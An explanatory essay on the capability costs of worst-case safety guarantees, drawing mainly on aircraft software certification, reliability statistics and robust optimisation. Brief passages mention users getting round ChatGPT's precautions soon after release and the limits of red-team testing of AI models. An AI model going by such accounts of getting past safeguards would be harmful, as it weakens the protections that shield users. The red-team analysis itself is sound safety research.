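# What worst-case safety guarantees cost in capability: avionics, medical devices, driverless cars and frontier AI

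## What a worst-case guarantee is and what it can cost

A worst-case safety guarantee is a justified claim that the harm from a system will stay below a stated limit in every condition within a stated scope, not just on average. Aviation authorities, medical regulators and, more recently, the laboratories that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) sometimes demand roughly this kind of evidence before anyone may use a product. Producing the evidence costs money, which can itself reduce safety by making protective equipment more expensive. Baldwin's *Updating The Rules* (2013) reported that one angle-of-attack indicator, which warns a pilot that the wing is close to stalling, cost $500 to $600 for a home-built aeroplane and $5,000 to $6,000 installed in a certified one, whose design the authorities had formally approved.

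Greg Bowles of the manufacturers' association, who supplied those figures, called the difference "purely a bureaucratic cost". That is somewhat overstated, since the higher figure is for an installed device and the lower one is for the equipment alone. Still, the rule was meant to keep pilots safe, and it made a device that might save their lives too expensive for many.

What people give up and gain by insisting on a worst-case guarantee could easily differ between airliner software, medical devices, driverless cars and frontier AI. It also depends on what they mean by "guarantee", because people use the word for at least four different things.

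### Proof, failure rate, process and safety case

A mathematical proof is the strictest of the four. An engineer writes down what the system must never do, describes the world in which it will operate, and then proves that nothing the description allows can lead to a violation. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call these parts the safety specification, the world model and the verifier. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification, the general name for such methods, with a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The guarantee applies to the real system only if those assumptions are true. ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned aircraft and other aircraft, is a popular test case. A proof can establish that a network's output has some desired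 property for every sensor reading in a given range. If the sensor reports the wrong distance, the aircraft may still crash even though the proof is valid.

A numerical limit on the failure rate differs from a worst-case guarantee because it limits an average. For large passenger aircraft, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation authority, puts the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure condition at about one in a billion per flight hour. That probability is the expected number of occurrences over the life of every aeroplane of the type, divided by all the hours they fly, so some flights can be much riskier than the average. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe needs two failures, and the first can go unnoticed. The chance that the hidden failure is present is one in 10,000, and the second failure has a rate of one in 100,000 per hour,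 which gives a combined probability of one in a billion per hour. But an aeroplane already carrying the hidden fault has ten thousand times the average risk, so the FAA limits that exposure separately.

The rule that accompanies the number really is worst-case in form. Designers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and must show that the result is not catastrophic. High reliability alone does not exempt a part, though there are narrow exceptions, such as when a failure is so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen.

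Another kind of evidence shows that the developers followed a prescribed process. Engineers cannot test every state of a complex system, so the FAA lets them rely on what it calls development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a developer who uses the standard route for aircraft software should meet every objective for the software's criticality level and produce the associated records. None of this is directly a claim about harm. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls it a conundrum that the aircraft-level rules set tolerable failure rates while the software guidelines only require more evidence of correctness as the stakes rise. There may be a good reason why more reviews and tests should add up to a particular failure rate, but the guidelines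 do not give one.

The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (quoted in Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and AI laboratories have recently borrowed it for decisions about releasing models. A safety case can contain a proof, a failure rate, process records or all of them, so its strictness depends on its top claim, and the argument is only as good as its weakest necessary step. Rushby notes that after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

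Strictly speaking, a proof is a worst-case claim about everything its model covers, and the single-failure rule is a worst-case claim about all single failures. An average failure rate is a substitute for a worst-case claim, and process evidence is a less direct substitute. A safety case might be either a worst-case claim or a substitute for one. Even specialists use "guarantee" loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues apply it to a range of claims, from a formal proof, through a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, to an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

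The strictest kind of guarantee is not always the best choice. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, says that proofs scale badly to large systems and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, it says, but they can miss rare events, and they can fail when conditions drift away from the ones the engineers sampled. A proof about a very simplified model of flight conditions may be less informative about a passenger's safety than a decent average over real flights.

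Ordinary testing cannot provide a worst-case guarantee, however much of it is done. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can cover the possible inputs to a capable general-purpose system, because they are effectively unlimited.

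### The five forms of capability cost

Assurance is evidence and argument good enough to justify confidence in a safety claim. Capability cost is whatever people lose because someone requires assurance. It can be delay, added expense, extra computing power, restricted functions, or products that nobody builds.

It is easier to measure how long a safety requirement delays a product than to estimate the harm the delay causes. The FAA approved an angle-of-attack indicator for small aircraft in February 2014 after three years of consideration, according to General Aviation News (2014). An analyst can count the months between application and approval, or between the first sale in a market without the requirement and the first sale in a market with it. To estimate the harm, the analyst also has to know how many accidents the product would have prevented each month. Usually nobody knows that until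 the product has been in use for a while, and sometimes not even then.

The natural measure of the cost in money is the difference in price between the same article with and without certification, plus what the maker spent on getting approval. This comparison needs care because certified products may sell in smaller numbers and their price may include labour, as in Bowles's example. The price gap can also shrink while certification remains. By 2019 a small company called AeroVonics had FAA approval for an instrument priced under $1,000 that included angle of attack among its twelve functions, according to General Aviation News' *FAA certified multi-function instrument introduced for GA aircraft* (2019). The company credited new FAA certification policies, according to *Low cost multifunction instrument certified*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which lobbies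 for private pilots.

A product can also reach the market less useful than it could have been. Austin Heffernan, who owned an aircraft repair station in Maryland, told a congressional committee in 2014 that owners of older aeroplanes who fitted modern instruments could not legally use them to replace the less accurate originals (AOPA, *Small business owners say they need FAA changes to grow*). This loss can be measured by listing what the equipment can do, what the approval permits, and how often users would have wanted to do more than it permits. Some restrictions may even reduce safety. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* worried that designers who overestimate worst cases will build systems so cautious that they become less safe.

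Computing power is probably the easiest of the five to measure. Flight software has to finish every critical task on time even in the worst case, so certification depends on an estimate of worst-case execution time, the longest a task can take on the flight computer. On a chip with several processor cores, that estimate can become extremely large because the cores compete for the same memory. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (2021) cites an experiment in which a program designed to attack a shared part of the cache slowed another program by a factor of 300. According to *Real-Time Parallel Programming* (2023), the inflation of worst-case estimates grows exponentially with the number of cores. Engineers who reserve time for such interference leave much of the chip idle in normal operation. The ratio of the reserved time to the time the task normally takes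 measures how much processor capacity is given up for the guarantee.

Products that were never built are the hardest loss to see because they have no price, application date or disappointed customers. Often the only evidence is testimony, such as Heffernan's statement to the same committee that manufacturers could not afford to seek approval for equipment that owners of experimental aircraft were already buying. He had an interest in lighter rules, but that doesn't make his claim false.

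A change in the rules gives better evidence of how many products certification keeps off the market. The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems* (February 2014) set out a separate approval procedure for indicators that aeroplanes are not required to carry. Garrison recalls in *Ultimate Issue AOA Gets Revisited Again* that the devices were rare in small aeroplanes until then, and that a rush of products followed at prices from about $300 to more than $3,000. Counting launches before and after such a change, or on either side of a regulatory border, gives a rough estimate of the number of missing products. The estimate will still be too low, because this method finds products that were nearly ready but misses ideas that engineers dropped early because of the cost of certification.

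### Stall, displacement or better engineering

Requiring a worst-case guarantee can have three different results. Deployment may stall, leaving people with the fallback, meaning whatever they use while the assured product is unavailable (a human driver, an older device, or no indicator at all). People may switch to something with less assurance, which is displacement. Or the requirement may improve the engineering, because developers who have to work out what happens when each part fails will find faults they would otherwise have shipped.

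One rule can have several of these effects at once. Baldwin writes that in 2013 some pilots of certified aeroplanes did without the latest equipment, which is a stall, while others carried uncertified handheld devices on board, which is displacement. The certified instruments may well have been better engineered too, though the case offers no measure of this. Displacement is not necessarily harmful. Bowles credited uncertified handheld satellite navigation with a fall in the number of small aeroplanes that pilots flew into the ground by mistake.

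To tell the effects apart, an investigator needs a comparison group of similar products, users or years without the requirement. Otherwise, slow sales of a certified instrument might just mean that pilots don't want one. The investigator also needs a count of the harm from the fallback, because a three-year wait for a new device is a minor problem if the old one is nearly as safe, but a serious one if the old one kills people. Finally, the investigator needs a record of what users did instead, because sales figures for certified equipment don't distinguish pilots who bought nothing from those who bought an uncertified one.

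Better engineering is the easiest effect to claim and needs the most proof. The evidence is convincing when similar users suffer less harm per hour with the assured product and the improvement can be traced to a design change that the requirement forced. A lower accident rate among the product's users is not enough, because careful people may be more likely to buy it. The evidence on angle-of-attack indicators falls far short of this standard. Garrison did not know how widely pilots had adopted them after 2014 or whether anyone had studied their effect on accidents.

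### Who chooses the method, and when the maker answers for it

The cost of a guarantee depends partly on how regulators write the requirement. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a cliff to explain the choice between prescriptive and goal-based regulation. A prescriptive regulation requires the owner to install a one-metre rail at the edge, while a goal-based one requires the owner to prevent people from falling off and leaves the method open. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure, but checking the goal requires judging an argument that it has been met, so goal-based regimes tend to rely on safety cases.

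Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for the UK's aviation regulator, preferred rules that set goals. Under a prescriptive rule, they argue, an owner who has installed the required rail has met the legal duty, and if somebody falls anyway the blame moves to whoever wrote the rule. Prescriptive rules also record the best practice of their day and can prevent people from adopting better practice later. Small-aircraft rules had much the same problem. Where they did not cover a new technology, Baldwin reports, the FAA had to set "special conditions" case by case, which could take years. So prescriptive rules reduce capability mostly where a technology is new.

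Goals also create difficulties for firms without safety specialists. Penny and colleagues found that some contractors struggled to write a reasonable argument at all. They were used to documenting their effort, and now had to show how the product behaved. Rushby sees merit in both approaches. Standards draw on a whole industry's experience and set a solid minimum, but they change slowly and can suit a particular system poorly. A tailored safety case can be cheaper and stronger, but it lacks the collective scrutiny that goes into a standard. Aircraft software falls in between, with objectives that specify what developers must achieve but leave them some freedom over how.

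Researchers have not established which approach works better. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, looked for evidence for preferring one and drew no definitive conclusion. A review published by the UK government found little systematic comparison of the two and noted that pure versions of either are rare. Wilkinson, reviewing a paper by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, points out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster recommended both.

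Whether to intervene before or after a product is sold is a separate choice. Under premarket review, an authority examines the evidence before anyone may buy the product. Under liability, the maker sells first and pays compensation if the product injures someone. Every applicant has to pay for review and wait for it, including those whose products would never have hurt anyone. Liability lets harmless products go on sale at once, and the threat of a lawsuit gives makers a reason to take care. But compensation comes only after someone is hurt, and the victim has to trace the injury to its cause. Liability also deters weakly when the possible damage exceeds what the maker could pay, because any damage beyond that amount adds nothing to the maker's loss.

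Most regulated industries have both, and the two interact. If meeting a prescriptive rule fulfils the maker's legal duty, as Penny and colleagues describe, then a weak rule lets a dangerous product through and also helps protect its maker from liability afterwards.

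## The arithmetic of very strong guarantees

A regulator who reviews a product before sale needs evidence that it is safe, and the obvious evidence is a long test without a failure. A short calculation shows how long the test must be. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which is just under 5% when rn equals 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of surviving n hours, so if the system does survive, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than about 3/n.

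Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to separate trials as well as to hours. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. After 300 operations without that complication, a surgeon can rule out only rates above about 1%.

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, the test has to last 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. A thousand units would bring that down to 342 years, provided they all ran the final version of the software in realistic conditions. By the same rule, nobody can establish a driverless car's safety in a reasonable time by test driving alone.

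It also limits what AI laboratories can learn from red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into harmful answers. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts may still have a harm rate of 0.57%, and even after 2,100 prompts with no harmful answers, the rate may be 0.14%. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 test prompts. These figures treat the prompts as independent random samples, which makes the tests look more informative than they are, since real attackers choose their prompts.

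### Why cleverer testing does not close the gap

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. They found that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single unit, and 114 years with 10,000 units. Engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten fault-tolerant computers.

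Developers might try to extrapolate from how a program improves as they repair it, as Butler and Finelli did with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program was good enough for a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

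The last remaining faults are the ones that rarely cause errors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Each repair may also add a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures.

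Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the output that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that a shared failure occurring once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing, so engineers could easily wrongly conclude that their versions were independent.

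Redundancy adds much less to the evidence if we can't assume that components fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound from 2020 that does not need this assumption. For a system that fails only when both of its components fail, the bound adds the two components' clean tests together. A million clean tests of each would support a claim of at most about 1.5 failures per million demands (occasions when the system has to act). Assuming independence and multiplying the two components' limits would give about nine failures per trillion demands.

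Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception, though this doesn't help with flight controls. Butler and Finelli calculate that software receiving one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing to show that it meets their target, if each test took a tenth of a second.

Proof can also reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that engineers have proved correct except in one region of its inputs, so they need to sample only that region. If one run in 1,000 falls there, 3 million clean runs in the region give the same guarantee as 3 billion across all inputs. This works only if the engineers know how often real use enters the region and the proof is right.

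Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's beliefs and updates them on the evidence. An observer who begins with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failure should give it only even odds of running another t hours without failure. After a clean test of 1,000 hours, the chance of a further million hours without failure is about one in 1,000. To be more confident than that, the observer has to start with a strong belief that the program is good. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, essentially has to hold that belief before the test begins.

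The one-in-a-billion target probably isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a system that just meets it has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. Butler and Finelli called the industry's situation a "terrible bind" because it would have to either lower the requirement or give up measuring whether systems meet it.

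Aviation authorities kept the target for aircraft systems but, for the software, ask for evidence of a careful development process. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, did not let a safety assessment assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, testing can support that figure with about 30,000 failure-free demands. The designer then has to get the rest of the safety from separate protective equipment, which costs money but avoids relying on a software failure rate too low to verify.

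### The chance that the software has no faults

All of these sums treat software like a valve that is bound to fail sooner or later. But a program can be free of faults, at least of faults that could cause a dangerous failure, and then it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on this. Let p be the probability that the software has no such faults, and let q be its chance of failing on each demand if it does have them. The chance that it survives n independent demands is

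p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If p = 0.9, q = 1/1,000 and each flight counts as one demand, the chance of surviving 1,000 flights is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368, or about 93.7%. For 10,000 flights it is almost exactly 90%, and it stays there even for 100 million. If the software were certain to have faults, the chance would be 37% for 1,000 flights and practically zero for 10,000.

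This makes some strong claims much easier to support. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, imagine a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, which by the rule of three takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. Alternatively, the assessor could justify a 90% probability that the system has no faults.

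Strigini and Povyakalo say that 90% would satisfy the American rule that nobody should anticipate a catastrophic failure in the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby and colleagues use 99% in their illustration. A one in ten chance of a catastrophe is about what the one-in-a-billion target itself implies for a large fleet. But how bad the software is in the other 10% of cases matters a great deal. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that people would probably not accept a 10% chance of software that fails on one flight in 100.

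So an assessor also needs some evidence about q, which tests and early service can provide. Nobody knows what values of q to expect in faulty software, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that makes the prediction worst. Tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a large q, and a fault with a tiny q hardly matters, so the worst value is somewhere in between. With p = 0.9 and 1,000 flights without a failure, the worst case for the next 1,000 is a fault that causes a failure about once in 1,400 flights.

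Even on that assumption, software with p = 0.9 has about a 97% chance of surviving as many demands again as it has already survived. With p = 0.5, the chance is about 83%. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion would have said 50%. The worst-case chance falls as the prediction covers more demands. With p = 0.9, it is about 93% for ten times as many demands as the software has already survived, and it falls towards 90% after that.

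Rushby and colleagues think this explains how aircraft certification really works. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its life, while flight tests before approval might supply 1,000, far too few to support a prediction for its whole life. But the authority only needs confidence in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. This account is plausible but slightly uncomfortable, because part of the evidence comes from flights that carry passengers.

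The whole argument depends on p, so the estimate of p needs evidence behind it. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two possible sources. One is the developer's record of similar products, made by the same process, that turned out to have no faults. The other is data on the share of faults that the final checks usually catch, which an analyst can combine with an estimate of how many faults were there before those checks. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives address. They also propose counting how many such systems have run without such a failure.

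A simple formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper shows roughly how much history this takes. If a method has succeeded on all of its n previous projects, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, while 99% takes 98 out of 98. Each of those projects has to be very like the new one, and someone has to know that the earlier products were free of dangerous faults. Years of service without a failure make that likely but don't prove it. Strigini and Povyakalo show that it is enough for the earlier products to be "very nearly fault-free", but they admit that few organisations have collected the necessary data.

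The confidence is also fragile. A single dangerous failure in service reduces p to zero, and if the assessor still assumes the worst about q, almost nothing is left of the prediction. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly perfect product when it fails and look for the cause. I think that is a reasonable description of practice, but the claim can still be lost suddenly.

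The formula also assumes that demands are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If tests resemble one another, a bad program that passes the first will tend to pass the rest, so a long record without failures may be very weak evidence of reliability.

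No single pessimistic assumption is safe for every purpose. An assessor who knows nothing about q might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this seemingly harsh assumption, faulty software fails on half of all demands on average, so passing even a short test nearly rules it out. With p = 0.9 and 1,000 demands without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is then about one in 18,000, compared with about one in 38 under Strigini and Povyakalo's worst case. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes the general point that the most pessimistic starting belief depends on the evidence and on the claim.

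### What choosing by the worst case costs on average

Strigini and Povyakalo call pessimism "a two-edged sword", since it prevents dangerous errors but can make a prediction useless. It can also make a decision worse. Suppose that someone has to choose between two options whose results depend on circumstances:

| Circumstances | Probability | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.90 | 100 | 60 |
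| Poor | 0.09 | 90 | 60 |
| Worst | 0.01 | −200 | 50 |

A person who looks only at the worst case will choose B, because a gain of 50 is better than a loss of 200. But A's average result is 90 + 8.1 − 2 = 96.1, and B's is 54 + 5.4 + 0.5 = 59.9. Choosing B therefore gives up an average of 36.2 per decision, more than a third of A's average. B has the better average only if A's worst-case loss exceeds 3,820, about 19 times the loss in the table.

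That is a strong argument against choosing by the worst case when the probabilities are known. But the 1% is usually the probability that people know least about. With a loss of 200 this hardly matters, because A has the higher average until the probability of the worst case reaches about 13.5% (keeping the other two probabilities in the same proportion). Someone who knew only that the probability was between 0 and 5% could assume 5% and would still prefer A, with an average of 84.1 against 59.5. Choosing by the worst average over the probabilities that the evidence allows is less cautious than choosing by the worst outcome alone. Salako and Muhammad's method of assessing software is a version of this.

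The evidence needed to justify a gamble grows roughly in proportion to what the gamble could lose. If A could lose 10,000, it would be the better choice only if the worst case had a probability below about 0.39%, and by the rule of three it would take about 770 clean trials to show that. If A could lose a million, the probability would have to be below about one in 26,000, which would take about 77,000 clean trials to show. This seems to me the best reason for demanding something close to a worst-case guarantee when the possible harm is enormous, since no feasible test could then show that the risk is worth taking.

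*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the 95% limit as the real risk can backfire in later decisions, and concludes that it is better to be "candid than conservative". Suppose an old device fails once in 200 uses and a new one has not failed in 300. The rule of three gives the new device a limit of 1%, twice the old one's measured rate, although the new device may well be safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits.

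The average result of a single round is a good guide for someone who can absorb a loss and carry on, because gains from later rounds will make up for it. It is a poor guide when a loss is irreversible, because it leaves out the later rounds that the loss would destroy. Suppose the payoffs and probabilities are the same as before, but A's worst case ends the game and B's does not. A still has the higher expected total over a short series of rounds, but B overtakes it after about 105 rounds, because by then A has probably hit its worst case and stopped earning.

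### The price of robustness

Real designs often have many uncertain quantities, and a planner can protect against some of them going wrong without assuming that they all will. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim worked out what this costs in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They consider a plan that must keep a total within a limit b. The plan uses an amount x_j of each item j, and each unit of the item is expected to add a_j to the total but may add up to d_j more or less. The planner picks a number Γ (gamma) of items that may all take their worst values at once, and requires that

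Σ a_j x_j + (the sum of the Γ largest values of d_j |x_j|) ≤ b

Setting Γ to zero gives no protection, and setting it to n, the number of uncertain items, gives a full worst-case guarantee. For values in between, the plan is certain to stay within the limit if no more than Γ items deviate. It will probably do so even if more deviate, since some errors will cancel others. If the deviations are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of breaking the limit is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). The FAA's single-failure rule resembles setting Γ to one, since it covers one failed component.

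One of their examples is a packing problem with 200 items to choose from, a weight limit of 4,000, and weights that may be wrong by 10%. The best selection is worth 5,592 with no protection against these errors and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. Protecting against about 37 simultaneous errors lowers the value by only 1.54%, and a sharper version of their bound then puts the chance of exceeding the weight limit at no more than 0.57%. Protecting against 82 lowers the value by about 3.3% and brings the bound down to around five in a billion.

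On these figures, a very strong guarantee sacrifices little performance, and the last step from "almost never" to "never" adds the least safety for the performance lost. The loss is small because there are many small, independent errors. With 200 uncertain items, the simple formula requires protection against about 91 of them to reduce the chance of breaking the limit to one in a billion. With ten items, it requires protection against 20, so the planner has to protect against all ten and loses as much performance as under an absolute guarantee. If the errors share a cause, as the mistakes in Knight and Leveson's 27 programs often did, the formula does not apply, and the chance of breaking the limit may be much higher than it suggests.

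## Airliner software: how DO-178C works, what it costs and what it prevents

Two flight computers on an airliner that run the same program contain the same mistakes, and so does every other aircraft of the type. Testing cannot rule such mistakes out, so aviation authorities rely on evidence of careful development. Developers usually provide this evidence by following DO-178C, guidelines that the US standards body RTCA completed in 2011 and that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C. They may use another method, but under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), they then have to persuade the agency that it gives an equivalent level of software safety.

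### From hazard to approval

The manufacturer's engineers begin by listing the functions of the whole aircraft, such as flight control or fuel management, and asking what would happen if each one stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it should not. Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than a simple loss. The engineers then sort the possible results, called failure conditions, by severity. A minor one slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, and a major one does either significantly. In a hazardous one, the crew may be too overloaded or distressed to do its job properly. A catastrophic one prevents the aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

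A program's software level, from A to E, depends on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Each level has its own set of objectives that the developer has to show are met. The counts of objectives for the 1992 version, DO-178B, come from Rushby.

| Worst failure condition | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 66 | 71 |
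| Hazardous | B | 65 | 69 |
| Major | C | 57 | 62 |
| Minor | D | 28 | about 25 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to a catastrophic failure condition, which is an event in an aircraft system. The figure is about one in 10 million per flight hour for a hazardous condition and one in 100,000 for a major one. Rushby gives two explanations of where the billion came from. In the first, 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the limit for each condition is about one in a billion per hour. The second starts from an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused about a tenth of those accidents, and dividing that tenth among 100 conditions again gives one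 in a billion. Many fleets now have thousands of aircraft, so the first calculation would give a stricter limit today, but the authorities have kept the old one.

DO-178C itself sets no failure rate for software, even at level A. A higher level only means more evidence that the program meets its requirements.

Holloway and Graydon of NASA reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C for the FAA in *Explicate ’78* (2018), which sets out what each level adds. At level D, the developer writes high-level requirements for the software, checks them against the requirements for the aircraft system, and tests the finished program against them. Nobody has to review the source code. Level C adds a tier of detailed requirements, checks on the design and source code, and enough testing to run every statement in the program.

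The main change at level B is independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. A team can check its own work on twelve objectives at level C, but those objectives need an independent check at level B. Level A requires independent checks for more objectives and adds only two new objectives. One is a demanding measure of test coverage, and the other is a check on any machine code that engineers cannot trace to the source code.

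Tracing is a large part of the work at every level above E. Suppose an aircraft must keep the fuel in its two wings roughly balanced. A high-level software requirement might be to open a transfer valve when one tank holds 500 kg more than the other. A detailed requirement would specify which sensor values the program compares and how often, a few lines of code would make the comparison, and tests would try differences of 499 kg and 501 kg. The developer records the links between the requirements, code and tests, so a reviewer can find out why a line of code is there or which test covers a requirement. Code that serves no requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody wanted.

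The authority first agrees with the manufacturer which regulations apply, and the software developer submits a plan for meeting the objectives. Reviewers then examine the results at several stages while the work is in progress. In the United States, many of these reviewers are engineers employed by the company and approved by the FAA. This is a conflict of interest, although Rushby points out that insiders may know the system better than outsiders would, and that the arrangement makes far more reviewers available. The FAA gives final approval only to a complete aircraft or engine, because hazards often come from interactions between systems that seemed separate.

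### The coverage test at level A

Level A requires a measure of test coverage that level B does not, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program chooses between two courses, and its conditions are the true-or-false questions the choice depends on. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose that a program sounds an alarm if (A and B) or C, where A means that the aircraft is low, B means that it is descending fast, and C means that someone is pressing a test button. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

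| Test | A: low | B: descending fast | C: button pressed | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds |
| 2 | false | true | false | silent |
| 3 | true | false | false | silent |
| 4 | true | false | true | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so they show that the aircraft's height affects the alarm. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in B and show that the rate of descent does too. Tests 3 and 4 differ only in C and show that the button works. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can be enough.

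Level B requires only that the decision come out true in one test and false in another, which tests 1 and 2 achieve. If a programmer forgot the rate of descent and wrote "A or C", the program would pass both of those tests but fail test 3. MC/DC can miss errors too. Suppose the programmer makes the alarm sound when either "A and B" or C is true, but not when both are. The program would pass all four tests, but the alarm would stay silent if someone pressed the button while the aircraft was low and descending fast.

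MC/DC has two benefits besides thorough testing. Testers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that vague requirements will not produce enough tests to cover every branch, so developers have to write detailed ones. Measuring coverage also exposes code that none of the tests can reach. DO-178C does not explain these benefits, which makes it hard to replace MC/DC with something cheaper. A new method might test the code equally well but lose the other two benefits without anyone noticing.

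### What the assurance costs

Avionics companies rarely publish their costs, so the evidence is thin. The most useful figures are lines of code per day at each level, which Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, took from page 28 of a report for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. That report, apparently from January 2009, estimated the cost of certifying radio communications equipment under DO-178B. For a program of 50,000 lines, its figures imply the following amounts of work:

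| Level | Lines per day | Person-days for 50,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 4,170–16,670 |
| B | 8–20 | 2,500–6,250 |
| C | 15–40 | 1,250–3,330 |
| D | 25–64 | 780–2,000 |

At an assumed $1,000 per person per day, the program would cost $4.2 million to $16.7 million at level A, and $0.8 million to $2 million at level D. Level A is about five times as expensive at the low end and eight times at the high end. It also takes much more work than level B, even though the two have almost the same number of objectives, so counting objectives is a poor way to estimate cost.

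These figures probably exaggerate how much work the assurance itself adds. The report describes them as industry experience, and Koopman says other cost models in it are less pessimistic. Software that could crash an aircraft is also probably harder to write than software that could only inconvenience the crew, whatever the rules require. In Koopman's own experience, a good team writing solid software that is important but not life-critical manages up to 16 lines a day. Compared with that, level A takes 1.3 to 5.3 times as much work.

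Records from a Brazilian company fit the Eurocontrol range quite well. From June 2013 to December 2017, the company developed level A fly-by-wire software, which carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The project produced about 170,000 lines of code in 270,560 hours, or about five lines per eight-hour day. More people worked on verification at its peak (55) than on coding (45), as expected, since 43 of the 71 objectives concern verification. However, a US supplier wrote part of the software, and the published figures don't show whether the lines and the hours cover the same work.

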